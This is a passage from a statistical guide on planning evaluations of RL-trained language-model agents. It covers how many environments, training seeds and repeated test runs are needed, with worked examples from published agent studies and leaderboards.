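The estimated size of the amygdala's responses hardly changed between the two analyses, but the uncertainty grew because 20 faces and 3 shapes are a small sample of those the researchers could have used.

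The fusiform face area, a region known for responding to faces, had the strongest response to faces in the standard analysis (z = 31) but no significant difference between faces and shapes in the new one. Its response varies so much from face to face that 20 faces were too few to estimate the average precisely. Similarly, an RL agent could show a large and statistically clear gain in each of several environments, but the gains could differ so much that the average for the population of environments remains uncertain.

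The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because in many of the datasets everyone saw the stimuli in the same order, and some of the apparent variation between stimuli could come from that order. But in another task from the same collection, the drop was much larger when people shared a few stimuli than when the stimuli came from a large pool. In the arithmetic condition, the software drew problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and allowing for variation between problems reduced the average z-score by only 4%. In the story condition, nearly everyone heard the same six stories, and the reduction was 45%.

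The researchers also ran simulations in which the true difference between categories was zero. With up to 64 participants and at least 16 stimuli, the standard analysis found a "significant" effect as often as 65% of the time, at a cutoff meant to limit such false positives to 5%. As the researchers expected, false positives became more common with more participants and less common with more stimuli.

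### An agent leaderboard with nearly 30,000 attempts

Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares language models on nine benchmarks, including ones for airline customer service, web browsing, competitive programming and reproducing the results of scientific papers. Each benchmark is roughly one environment in the sense used here, except that web browsing is one kind of environment.

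The data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two models. The models ran inside 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Only nine models appeared on all nine benchmarks, and not every model ran in every scaffold.

The researchers used generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing. It first divides the variation in scores among its sources, much like the four-part formula above, and then predicts how reliable a different design would be. These are the estimated shares, on a statistical scale suited to pass-or-fail results:

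| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 29.9% |
| Some tasks are harder than others in the same benchmark | 29.7% |
| Some scaffolds do better than others | 4.0% |
| Some models do better than others | 3.2% |
| Some models do relatively better on particular benchmarks | 1.5% |
| Other combinations of these factors | 15.0% |
| Unexplained | 16.8% |

The large shares for benchmarks and tasks don't harm a ranking, because a hard benchmark is hard for every model that takes it. The 1.5% does, and it is nearly half as large as the 3.2% that reflects lasting differences between models. A model's lead on a single benchmark may owe much to how well that benchmark happens to suit it, and more tasks from the same benchmark will reproduce the advantage.

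Hardy and colleagues express the result as reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the scores track the lasting differences between models. For each benchmark, they calculated how much the reliability of its model ranking would improve with infinitely many similar tasks. The largest improvement was about 0.10, for an airline benchmark with only 50 tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability there was limited mainly by the scaffolds. Each benchmark used only two or three, and different models did better in different scaffolds.

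Using more benchmarks helped much more. With the same total number of tasks, the ranking's predicted reliability rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. The study's estimates, put into its formula with a single scaffold, suggest that reliability with one benchmark could not get much above 0.46, however many tasks were used.

Spreading tasks across more benchmarks could also save money. Running the full set of tasks cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost an estimated $8,144 and give an estimated reliability of about 0.71.

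Some benchmarks contribute more to reliability than others, however. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, reduced reliability more than removing any other single benchmark because it separates the models unusually well. A ninth benchmark that hardly distinguishes between models would help much less than the formula implies. The study also ranks different models and does not measure what RL training adds to one of them, so its percentages cannot supply a value of tau for an RL study. It does show that the limit on what more tasks can achieve is significant enough to matter in ordinary agent testing.

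### What counts as one environment

The variance formula assumes that the E environments are independent draws from the population. Ten shopping sites built from the same template violate this assumption. If the trained agent does well in one, it will probably do well in the others, so the tenth adds little information about environments in general.

When counting environments, treat them as related if they share something that affects the gain, such as their rules, commands, observation format or the program that generated them. Xi and colleagues' BabyAI-trained agent seemed to rely on a list of valid actions, so for that agent, all environments with such a list are related, even if one is about cooking and another about crafting. Environments that share only their subject may be less closely related than they look.

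The correlation between gains in the same family of environments, rho, is the share of the variance in gains that lies between families rather than within them. If rho is 0, gains in the same family are no more alike than gains in different families. If rho is 1, every environment in a family has the same gain, so testing a hundred of them gives no more information than testing one.

Suppose a study tests m environments from each of k families. The variance between families is rho·tau², and averaging over k families divides it by k. The variance within families is (1−rho)·tau², and averaging over all k·m environments divides it by k·m. Adding the two gives:

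tau²/(k·m) × [1 + (m−1)·rho]

The expression in square brackets is called the design effect. It is the factor by which the relationships within families inflate the variance. Dividing the number of environments by the design effect gives the effective number of environments:

effective number = k·m / [1 + (m−1)·rho]

As m grows, this number approaches k/rho. Adding more environments from the same families therefore helps only up to a limit, as does adding more tasks from the same environment. For a claim about unfamiliar software, WebGym's 1,167 websites form a single family, and at a rho of 0.3 they would count as about three environments.

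### Eight hundred environments from eight families

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) shows how large the difference can be. To create each environment, a program picks a mathematical problem and solves it, and a language model then turns the problem into a scenario with its own story and at least ten tools.

In one example, the agent manages equipment at a wheelchair-basketball training centre. Each day for nine days, it chooses which of 11 items to put on a shelf with limited space, and one budget has to last the whole period. The agent can't see an item's true value until it looks it up with a tool. The underlying task is the standard knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that will fit.

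The team trained a Qwen3.6 model on three families of problems (inventory, delivery routes and negotiation) and tested it on eight others, with exactly 100 environments from each. Scores run from 0 for a simple default strategy to 100 for the best possible result:

| Unseen family | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 11.7 | 84.3 | 72.6 |
| Quadratic programming | 16.2 | 79.5 | 63.3 |
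| Linear programming | 14.3 | 66.1 | 51.8 |
| Sequential stopping | 35.0 | 76.7 | 41.7 |
| Facility location | 39.0 | 64.6 | 25.6 |
| Scheduling with due dates | 39.0 | 53.7 | 14.7 |
| Scheduling | 52.2 | 60.7 | 8.5 |
| Sequential search | 31.0 | 37.6 | 6.6 |

These 800 environments fall between tasks and environments as this reference defines them. Each has its own story, numbers and tools, so they vary more than 800 shopping requests in one web shop would. But all 100 knapsack environments pose the same kind of problem. In one knapsack trial, the untrained model spent nearly all of its budget in the first three of seven periods, while the trained model planned for all seven. An agent that learns to plan for every period will improve in most of the 100.

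With m = 100 and a rho of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 800 environments provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. At a rho of 0.5, they provide about as much as 16. These values of rho are assumptions, but a value near zero is hard to believe because the gains range from 7 to 73 points between families. Treating the 800 as independent would make the confidence interval for the average gain 5.5 times too narrow at a rho of 0.3 and 7 times too narrow at 0.5.

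For a claim about new families of problems, the sample size is the number of families, which is eight. The figures of 26 and 16 are consistent with this because they describe how many environments, each from a different family, would give the same precision. That precision depends almost entirely on the eight family averages, which have a mean gain of 35.6 points and a standard deviation of 25.5. The standard error is therefore 9.0, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 57 points. Training clearly helped on average, but the interval is wide for a study of 800 environments, and adding another thousand knapsack problems would barely change it.

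Even eight may overstate the number of independent environments. The three largest gains all come from families in which one budget must last several periods, and the two scheduling families are closely related. Shen and colleagues sort the eight families into three groups, with average gains of 63, 24 and 16 points. All eight also come from one generator. The table covers only one trained agent, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

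The team also tested the agent on three benchmarks from outside the generator. Its average score on ten parts of a test of function calling (using software tools through structured commands) rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and its travel-planning score rose from 70.0 to 79.4. In a simulated online business that runs for 365 days, its final balance, averaged over five attempts, rose from about 54,000 to 183,000. These three results support a claim about agents in general more than several hundred further environments from the generator would, because each comes from a family that the 800 do not include.

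## Calculating the number of environments

A claim about named environments needs only those environments. The four claims about a population each have their own calculation, and the answers range from six environments to several hundred. All four calculations assume that the researchers drew the environments at random and that the environments are unrelated. If the environments are related, the effective number of environments is the one to compare with these answers.

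### An average gain

According to *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (2001), calculating a sample size requires a significance level, the smallest effect of scientific interest, the desired power, and estimates of any other unknown quantities. The significance level is usually 5% and the power 80%. For an average gain, researchers then need to choose delta, the smallest average gain worth detecting, and estimate tau, the spread of the true gain from one environment to another.

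With plenty of tasks and training runs, the standard error of the average gain is close to tau/√E. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below that line half the time. For the estimate to clear the line 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Skeptric's *Statistical Testing*, a blog post on this calculation, adds the two numbers to get 2.8. Setting delta equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for E gives:

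E ≈ (2.8 × tau / delta)²

This treats tau as known, but a team has to estimate it from the same few environments. R4DS's *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes*, a set of statistics notes, advises using the t-distribution for very small samples. The t-distribution replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier: 3.18 for four environments, 2.57 for six and 2.26 for ten. Adding two environments to the formula's answer roughly makes up for this, although the total can still be one short when it is below about eight. The table includes these corrections:

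| True average gain | tau = 6 | tau = 12 | tau = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 73 | 285 | 1,227 |
| 5 points | 14 | 48 | 198 |
| 10 points | 6 | 14 | 51 |

Halving the gain or doubling tau roughly quadruples the number of environments needed. The middle row with tau at 6 is a reasonable starting point for a study like the web-shop one, whose gains had a spread of about 6 points. The last column suits a study like the one with eight families of math problems, where the spread between families was 25.5.

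Delta should be the smallest gain that would matter to someone, which may be well below the gain the team hopes for. Planning around the hoped-for gain produces an underpowered study, and Skeptric warns that significant results from such studies tend to exaggerate the effect. With four environments, an average gain is significant only if it exceeds about 1.6 times the observed spread. If the spread is 6 points, the average has to reach 9.5 points. A team whose training really adds 5 points would therefore either find no significant gain or report one that is typically about double the true gain.

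The formula also assumes that the team measures both the trained agent and the comparison model in every environment. R4DS describes a design that instead puts different subjects in each group, which needs about 125 subjects in total to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Measuring the same subjects in both conditions takes about 31 if the differences vary as much as the scores. It usually takes fewer, because differences between an agent's scores in two conditions tend to vary less than the scores.

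### More gains than losses

Testing whether an agent improves in most environments doesn't require an estimate of tau. The sign test counts the environments where the score rose and those where it fell, then computes the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided. If the score rises in four out of four environments, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. It is 0.063 for five out of five and 0.031 for six out of six. A significant result at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least six environments, and with exactly six, the agent must improve in all of them.

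More environments leave room for some losses. The same coin-flip calculation gives these limits at the 5% level:

| Environments | Losses allowed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 9–11 | 1 |
| 12–14 | 2 |
| 15–16 | 3 |
| 17–19 | 4 |
| 20–22 | 5 |
| 23–24 | 6 |
| 25 | 7 |

*Sign Test Critical Values Table* (Sarty, 2020) gives the same limits as the table above, except that its limits are 3 losses for 14 environments and 6 for 25. The table above allows only 2 losses in 14, because 3 give a p-value of 0.057, and allows 7 in 25, because 7 give a p-value of 0.043.

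Ties don't count towards the total. For example, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compares two versions of a decision-tree learner. The tuned version did better on 10 of 14 data sets, worse on 2 and equally well on 2. Dropping the ties leaves 12 data sets with two losses, which is just enough for significance.

The minimum of six environments is often too few to detect a real improvement. An agent that improves in 80% of the population of environments would improve in all six only 26% of the time. For 80% power, the team needs 12 environments if the agent improves in 90% of the population, about 20 if it improves in 80%, about 50 at 70%, and about 200 at 60%.

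The sign test makes no assumption about how the gains are distributed, but it discards their size, so five gains of one point outweigh a single loss of thirty. Each environment also needs enough tasks to determine the sign of its gain reliably, because wrong signs move the count towards an even split.

Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also ranks the gains by size and usually has more power. However, it has the same smallest possible two-sided p-value, which is 0.125 with four environments, so neither test can give a significant result with only four.

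### Failures in almost no environment

Suppose the team defines failure in advance and then sees none in E environments. If the agent really worked in only a share q of the population, the chance of E successes in a row would be q^E. When that chance is 5% or less, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the agent works in more than that share. The second column gives the number of environments needed when there are no failures, and the third allows one:

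| Works in at least | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of environments | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Before the test, a team has to choose how many failures it will allow. If it plans for 29 environments with no failures, sees one failure and extends the test to 46, it has given itself two chances to pass, and its confidence is lower than 95%.

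If an agent is tested in a large number of environments, E, and never fails, its true failure rate is probably below roughly 3/E. For example, 100 environments without a failure support a claim of at most about 3% failures. Smaller samples support much weaker claims, and four environments without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

These counts also don't account for how likely a good agent is to pass. An agent that works in 95% of environments has only a 23% chance of passing 29 in a row, so a team aiming for the 90% claim will probably need the larger design unless its agent almost never fails.

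Some teams want to estimate the share of successes instead of showing that it exceeds a threshold. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on how far an average of independent values can stray from the truth, whatever the shape of their distribution. For values between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, it requires:

E ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × margin²)

Guaranteeing a margin of 10 percentage points takes 185 environments, and 5 points takes 738. The usual approximation for percentages gives about 97 environments for the 10-point margin, so the guarantee nearly doubles the number required. Guaranteeing a margin for an average gain takes even more environments because a gain can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points. This doubles the range and quadruples the count, to 738 environments for a margin of 10 points. The formula for an average gain requires far fewer because it uses an estimate of tau instead of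 allowing for the worst case.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) applies the inequality to AI evaluation. It defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, each containing many problems, so its tasks correspond to environments here. Its bound on the error has two parts. The first shrinks with more problems per task, and the second shrinks only with more tasks. The paper later merges them into a single error that shrinks as the product of the two numbers grows, but this contradicts the earlier bound, because adding problems cannot reduce the second part.

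### The next environment

The next-environment claim needs a range for a single result, which statisticians call a prediction interval. The confidence interval around an average covers only the uncertainty about the average, while the prediction interval also allows for how much the new environment may differ from it:

average gain ± t × s × √(1 + 1/E)

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured gains and t is the multiplier from the t-distribution. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new environment's own variation, and the 1/E accounts for the error in the average.

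Adding environments shrinks only the second part. The interval extends 3.6 times s on either side with four environments, 2.4 times with ten and 2.1 times with twenty. With unlimited data, it would still extend 1.96 times tau on either side, so about twenty environments are enough to get within 10% of the narrowest possible interval. If the interval still includes large losses, the agent is unpredictable, and testing it in more environments will not make it more predictable.

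The formula assumes that gains follow a normal distribution. This assumption matters more here than for an average because the interval describes the extremes. A simpler method avoids it by using the lowest and highest gains so far as the interval. The gain in the next environment will fall between them with probability (E − 1)/(E + 1), which is only 60% for four environments and reaches 95% at 39.

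### The counts side by side

| Claim | Conditions | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Improved in named environments | Enough tasks in each | Those named |
| Improves on average | True gain of 5 points, tau of 6, 80% power | 14 |
| Improves on average | True gain of 5 points, tau of 12, 80% power | 48 |
| Improves in most | Smallest possible number, no losses | 6 |
| Improves in most | True share of 80%, 80% power | 20 |
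| Works in at least 90% | No failures | 29 |
| Works in at least 95% | No failures | 59 |
| Share of successes within 10 points | No assumption about the share | 185 |
| Range for the next environment | Normally distributed gains | About 20 |
| Range for the next environment | No assumption about the distribution | 39 |

Some RL studies already reach the middle of this table. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments, each with a program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and in another it solves a Sudoku. They held out 50 environments at random and tested on 50 problems from each. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 games and puzzles that a model has to solve from images. They chose 30 at random to hold out in every experiment and generated 100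 test problems for each.

If tau were 7 points, 30 environments would be enough to detect an average gain of about 3.7 points with 80% power, and 50 would be enough to detect about 2.8. Both teams chose environments at random from a fixed pool, so their results also apply to the rest of the pool, but less clearly to other kinds of environment. For example, all 50 held-out environments in Zeng and colleagues' study share one interface, in which the model reads a problem as text and writes an answer.

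### Ten agents tested in four environments each

Xi and colleagues tested each of their ten agents in only four held-out environments. The 7B model that trained in the web shop gained 2.09 points in SearchQA, 7.12 in TextCraft and 12.21 in BabyAI, and lost 2.43 in ALFWorld.

The average of these four gains is 4.75 and their standard deviation is 6.32. Dividing 6.32 by √4 gives a standard error of 3.16. With four environments the t multiplier is 3.18, so the 95% confidence interval extends 10.1 points either way, from −5.3 to 14.8. On this evidence, training in the web shop could lower the average score in new environments by about 5 points or raise it by nearly 15.

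The prediction interval for a fifth environment is 4.75 ± 22.5 points (3.18 × 6.32 × √1.25 = 22.5), or about −18 to 27. Even if the true average were exactly 4.75 and tau exactly 6.32, about 23% of environments would show a loss, assuming gains are normally distributed.

The sign test is no more encouraging, since three gains and one loss give a p-value of 0.63.

Detecting an average gain of 4.75 with 80% power requires (2.8 × 6.32 / 4.75)² + 2 ≈ 16 environments. Xi and colleagues were right to test the trained and untrained models in the same environments, because raw scores vary so much between environments that a design with separate sets for each model would need more than 600.

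The same calculation for all ten agents gives the following results, in percentage points. The last column is the number of environments needed to detect a true average gain of 5 points if the observed spread were correct:

| Model and training environment | Average gain | Spread | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WebShop | 6.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 to 12.3 | −7 to 20 | 7 |
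| 3B, SearchQA | 4.7 | 4.3 | −2.1 to 11.5 | −11 to 20 | 8 |
| 3B, TextCraft | −0.7 | 1.8 | −3.5 to 2.2 | −7 to 6 | 4 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 4.9 | 4.6 | −2.4 to 12.2 | −11 to 21 | 9 |
| 3B, BabyAI | 1.4 | 9.0 | −13.0 to 15.8 | −31 to 34 | 28 |
| 7B, WebShop | 4.7 | 6.3 | −5.3 to 14.8 | −18 to 27 | 15 |
| 7B, SearchQA | 5.9 | 12.6 | −14.2 to 26.0 | −39 to 51 | 53 |
| 7B, TextCraft | 6.7 | 4.6 | −0.6 to 13.9 | −10 to 23 | 9 |
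| 7B, ALFWorld | 3.1 | 3.5 | −2.5 to 8.7 | −9 to 16 | 7 |
| 7B, BabyAI | −3.2 | 10.5 | −20.0 to 13.5 | −41 to 34 | 37 |

Every prediction interval includes losses. Only the 3B model trained in the web shop has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. Because this is one success in ten attempts, it is weaker evidence than one success in a single planned test.

Xi and colleagues describe transfer to unseen environments as positive in most cases, and 28 of their 40 results are gains. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the test doesn't apply because the 40 results come from only five test environments. All 16 results in TextCraft and BabyAI are gains, while the other three environments have 12 gains and 12 losses. Xi and colleagues notice this pattern and suggest that TextCraft and BabyAI depend less on background knowledge. A different choice of five environments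 could easily have changed the overall count.

The intervals assume that gains are normally distributed, and four values are too few to check this. Demšar points out that the assumption matters most with fewer than about 30 data sets, which is also when normality tests are least able to detect a violation. For the 3B web-shop model, significance depends on this assumption. Its four gains are significant according to the t-distribution, but the sign test, which doesn't assume normality, gives a p-value of 0.125.

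Xi and colleagues also chose their environments to differ in features such as the kind of feedback and whether the agent sees a list of valid actions. This is a sensible way to look for causes of success and failure, but it doesn't produce a random sample of any population. The intervals show what the four results would imply if the environments were a random sample. They also apply to individual trained agents, so they leave out variation between training runs.

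### Where tau comes from

A team needs a value for tau before it has any results. Gerstman (2003), in a statistics handout, names prior studies, pilot studies and general knowledge of the subject as the usual sources. He adds that sample-size calculations are always rough, and that problems come more from the values people enter than from small differences between formulas.

Published tables are a good start if they list the score in each environment. Besides their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained separate models in six small environments, among them a mini Sudoku and a tic-tac-toe quiz, and tested each one in the other five. They did this once with text and once with images. Pooling the spreads (averaging their squares and taking the square root) gives an estimate from each experiment:

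| Experiment | Pooled spread of gains |
|---|---|
| Web shop, household and three others, 3B model | 5.3 |
| Web shop, household and three others, 7B model | 8.3 |
| Six small environments, text | 5.9 |
| Six small environments, images | 6.8 |

The four values are fairly close, and for a true average gain of 5 points they imply between about 11 and 24 environments. But they come from agents that trained in a single environment and mostly gained little in others. Training that produces larger gains may also produce more variable ones, as with the eight families of mathematical problems.

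Similarity between training and test environments also affects the estimate. In the image version of Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on a puzzle about rotating a grid of numbers raised the score on reading a grid in a spiral by 27 points, but lowered the tic-tac-toe score by about 1. The large gain comes mostly from the similarity between the two grid puzzles. A team whose test environments don't closely resemble any training environment can expect a different spread of score changes, and probably smaller gains.

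The difference between two training methods can vary even more across environments. *AutoEnv* (2025) compares eight ways for an agent to learn from experience in six environments. With a Qwen model, the "Dynamics + Agent" method scored 24.8% on average and "Instruction + Agent" scored 22.3%. The first was ahead by 19 points in one environment and behind by 17 in another, and the differences had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 2.4 points would take more than 200 environments.

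A single small study gives a very poor estimate of tau. With four environments and normally distributed gains, the 95% confidence interval for tau runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed spread. For the 7B web-shop agent, that is 3.6 to 23.6 points. The number of environments needed, calculated earlier as 16, could therefore be as low as 7 or nearly 200. The interval is 0.69 to 1.8 times the observed spread with ten environments, and 0.80 to 1.3 times with thirty.

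A cautious team would pool several published tables and plan for a value of tau near the top of the range. It could also run a pilot in about ten environments, but any environment it uses to make choices about the agent would no longer count as held out. In any such study, the limited number of tasks per environment adds some noise to the spread, which makes tau look larger than it is. The resulting plan is still about right if the new study will use a similar number of tasks per environment.

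### When only five environments exist

When a field has only a handful of suitable environments, a team can instead use the formula to find the smallest effect that those environments could detect. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes using power calculations both to find the sample size for a given effect and to find the minimum detectable effect for a given sample size.

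With tau at 6 points, a study with five held-out environments can detect an average gain of about 10 points with 80% power. If the team needs one of the five for training, the smallest gain it can detect at that power rises to about 13 points. Few agents in the web-shop study's experiments gained that much in even one new environment. Unless the effect is very large, a study this small will probably fail to support a claim about the average gain.

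Building environments is becoming cheaper. *AutoEnv* describes a system that generates them automatically for about $4.12 each on average, and presents a benchmark of 36 made this way. A few dozen such environments could be enough for a claim about environments of that type. But they may resemble one another in ways that affect the gain, so the 36 would count as fewer than 36 independent environments for a claim about software that people wrote for other purposes.

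Otherwise, the team should narrow its claim to the environments it has. If it can list the whole population and test the agent in every environment, the choice of environments adds no uncertainty. If the agent then succeeds in five out of five, that is a complete count, and the remaining uncertainty comes from tasks and training runs. The result applies only to those five environments.

The same reasoning reduces the number needed for any short list. If E₀ is the answer from the usual formula and N is the length of the list, the number to draw at random is:

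E = E₀ / (1 + E₀/N)

For example, if 14 environments are needed for an unlimited population, only 10 are needed for a list of 30. Testing 10 is enough only for claims about that list. A team that makes claims about "unseen environments" in general still needs 14, along with a reason to think that the list represents environments outside it.

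## How many training runs and repeated tests to add

The counts in the previous section assume plenty of training runs, but many studies of language-model agents train each agent only once. More runs cost money that could pay for more environments, so a team needs to know how much its result would change if it trained the agent again.

### Retraining and retesting

A team can train again from a new seed, which produces a different agent, or test the same agent again on the same tasks. Testing again takes much less compute, but the results describe only that one agent.

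Call the standard deviation between repeated tests of one agent sigma_m (m for measurement). If a team trains S agents and tests each one M times on the same tasks in the same environments, training variation and test noise add this much variance to the average:

sigma_s²/S + sigma_m²/(S·M)

Suppose sigma_s is 2 points and sigma_m is 1.5. Testing one agent once gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the training method. Testing that agent ten times lowers it only to 2.1, because all ten tests share the agent's luck in training. Training ten agents and testing each once lowers it to 0.8.

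For a claim about one released agent, the training run is a fixed factor, so the first term drops out. Ten tests then bring the standard error down to about 0.5 points, and more training runs would not help because they produce other agents, which the claim doesn't cover. A claim that a training method works needs both terms. Researchers often test one agent carefully and then attribute the result to the method, which leaves out the variation between training runs, the larger source of error in this example.

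### Ten runs of one algorithm

RL researchers first ran into this problem with simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a standard algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They changed only the random seed between runs, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were far apart, and a statistical test over the course of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, readers would have concluded that one was better.

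Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and on average about six of those divisions will show a significant difference at a 5% cutoff. The experiment therefore shows that results from five runs can be badly misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The amount of variation also depended on the algorithm and the environment. With five runs each, the 95% confidence interval extended about 4% either side of the average for TRPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 37% for PPO on HalfCheetah. Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, and others reported only their best few. Henderson and colleagues suggested using power analysis to choose the number of runs, because they did not think any single number would suit every study.

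Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, turned this suggestion into a procedure. They first compared "Algo1" with "Algo2" on HalfCheetah, using five runs of each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031) even though the two algorithms were the same code.

Their procedure starts with a pilot study to estimate sigma, the standard deviation of the score between runs. If each agent gets only one test, sigma includes test noise. The difference between two averages of S runs has a variance of 2·sigma²/S, so the earlier formula for an average gain becomes:

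S ≈ 2 × (2.8 × sigma / delta)² runs per method

The formula has a 2 at the front because both methods vary between runs. When the team compares against the model before RL training, only the trained model varies between runs, so the 2 drops out and the team needs half as many runs. As with environments, when the formula gives a small number, the team needs one or two more runs to allow for estimating sigma.

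In a real comparison of two versions of one algorithm, five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with p = 0.1. Colas and colleagues calculated that a study this size had a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the one they had just seen. Ten runs of each would cut that chance to 19%. They ran ten and got p = 0.0037. (Planning around the difference seen in a pilot is as risky here as it is with environments.)

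Small pilots also tend to underestimate sigma. With five runs, the estimate is about 6% too low on average, and it can easily be 40% too low. In one calculation by Colas and colleagues, an estimate 40% too low cuts the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. They therefore advise at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the final study than the formula gives. Few teams that train language models could afford 20 pilot runs.

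### When some runs fail completely

The formula works best when scores follow a normal distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) checked this assumption in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using far more runs than usual. They trained each of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for a total of 11,800 runs. A run's score was its average reward over all of training.

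Only about 32% of the score distributions showed no significant departure from normal. Some of the others were skewed, and some had two peaks. In a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum up and balance it, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, scoring near zero, while the rest formed a separate group with much higher scores.

The usual summaries hide this pattern. Suppose 70% of runs score 70 and 30% score 0. The average is 49, although no run scores near 49. The standard deviation is 32, so "49 ± 32" covers 17 to 81 and leaves out every failed run. A confidence interval around the average is even less informative, because it shrinks as the team adds runs while the failure rate stays at 30%.

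A team that does only a few runs may also see no failures at all. If 30% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed 34% of the time, and five will all succeed 17% of the time. The team needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. That works well with 100 runs, but with five it is best to show every score. The study's 32% figure needs careful interpretation, because with 100 runs a normality test can detect departures too small to affect a comparison of averages. The separate group of failed runs is a more serious problem, because a team that finds one needs to report both how often training works and how good the agent is when it does.

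These agents learned from scratch on small control problems. Language-model agents start from a capable model, so complete failures may be rarer or take another form, and these percentages do not apply to them directly.

### One agent, tested ten times

Language-model agents' scores also vary when the same test is repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

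Each combination's ten scores spanned between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between tests had a median of 1.5 points and a maximum of 1.8. Turning off the deliberate randomness did not help, because rounding and the way servers group requests still change the model's output slightly.

A small difference between two attempts can change whether the model solves the task. In one pair of attempts, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first attempt, it then went on to "search for" a piece of code, and in the second, to "check" the source code. As a result, the model searched a single file in the first attempt and a whole folder in the second. Only the second attempt solved the task.

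Bjarnason and colleagues used the same power formula to calculate how many repeated tests are needed. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 tests of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. A single test of each can be enough to detect a 10-point difference. These tests rerun agents that are already trained, so even 36 of them would not show whether training again would produce an equally good agent.

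The repeated tests also cover only the same 500 tasks. One of the agents solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between tests. The formula for a success rate on 500 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which includes both this test noise and the chance selection of tasks. Test noise therefore accounts for about half of the variance. For a claim about software problems in general, unlimited retesting would lower the standard error only from 2.1 points to 1.5.

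A few repeats can still help in choosing an agent, though the choice will often be wrong. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling them apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

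Taking the best of three attempts nevertheless gave a reliably better program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first rejected attempts that broke the rules on using data, then chose the best on one set of flights and scored it on another, because the winning score on the first set is partly luck. An RL team can do much the same by training three agents and releasing the best one, as long as it measures that agent's gain in environments it did not use to choose it. The result then describes the released agent, or the procedure of training three and keeping one, and overstates what a single run would give.

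### What 1,030 runs showed about published improvements

The largest study of this problem in language-model agents, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), does not involve RL. It examines methods that improve an agent without changing the model's weights. These methods rewrite the agent's prompts, written skills, stored memories or surrounding software, test the new version, and keep changes that raise the score. One complete run of such a method is the equivalent of a training run.

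The study covered seven methods, six models and four benchmarks. The researchers repeated each method 8 or 16 times on every combination of model and benchmark they used it with, then tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. This gave 1,030 independent runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts, enough to measure test noise separately from variation between runs.

Test noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three of the benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line. The spread between runs ranged from zero to 12.3 points. For comparison, the researchers collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The new method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 points, and the middle half of the margins ranged from 1.2 to 6.6. None of the results included a measure of variation, and only six averaged more than one run.

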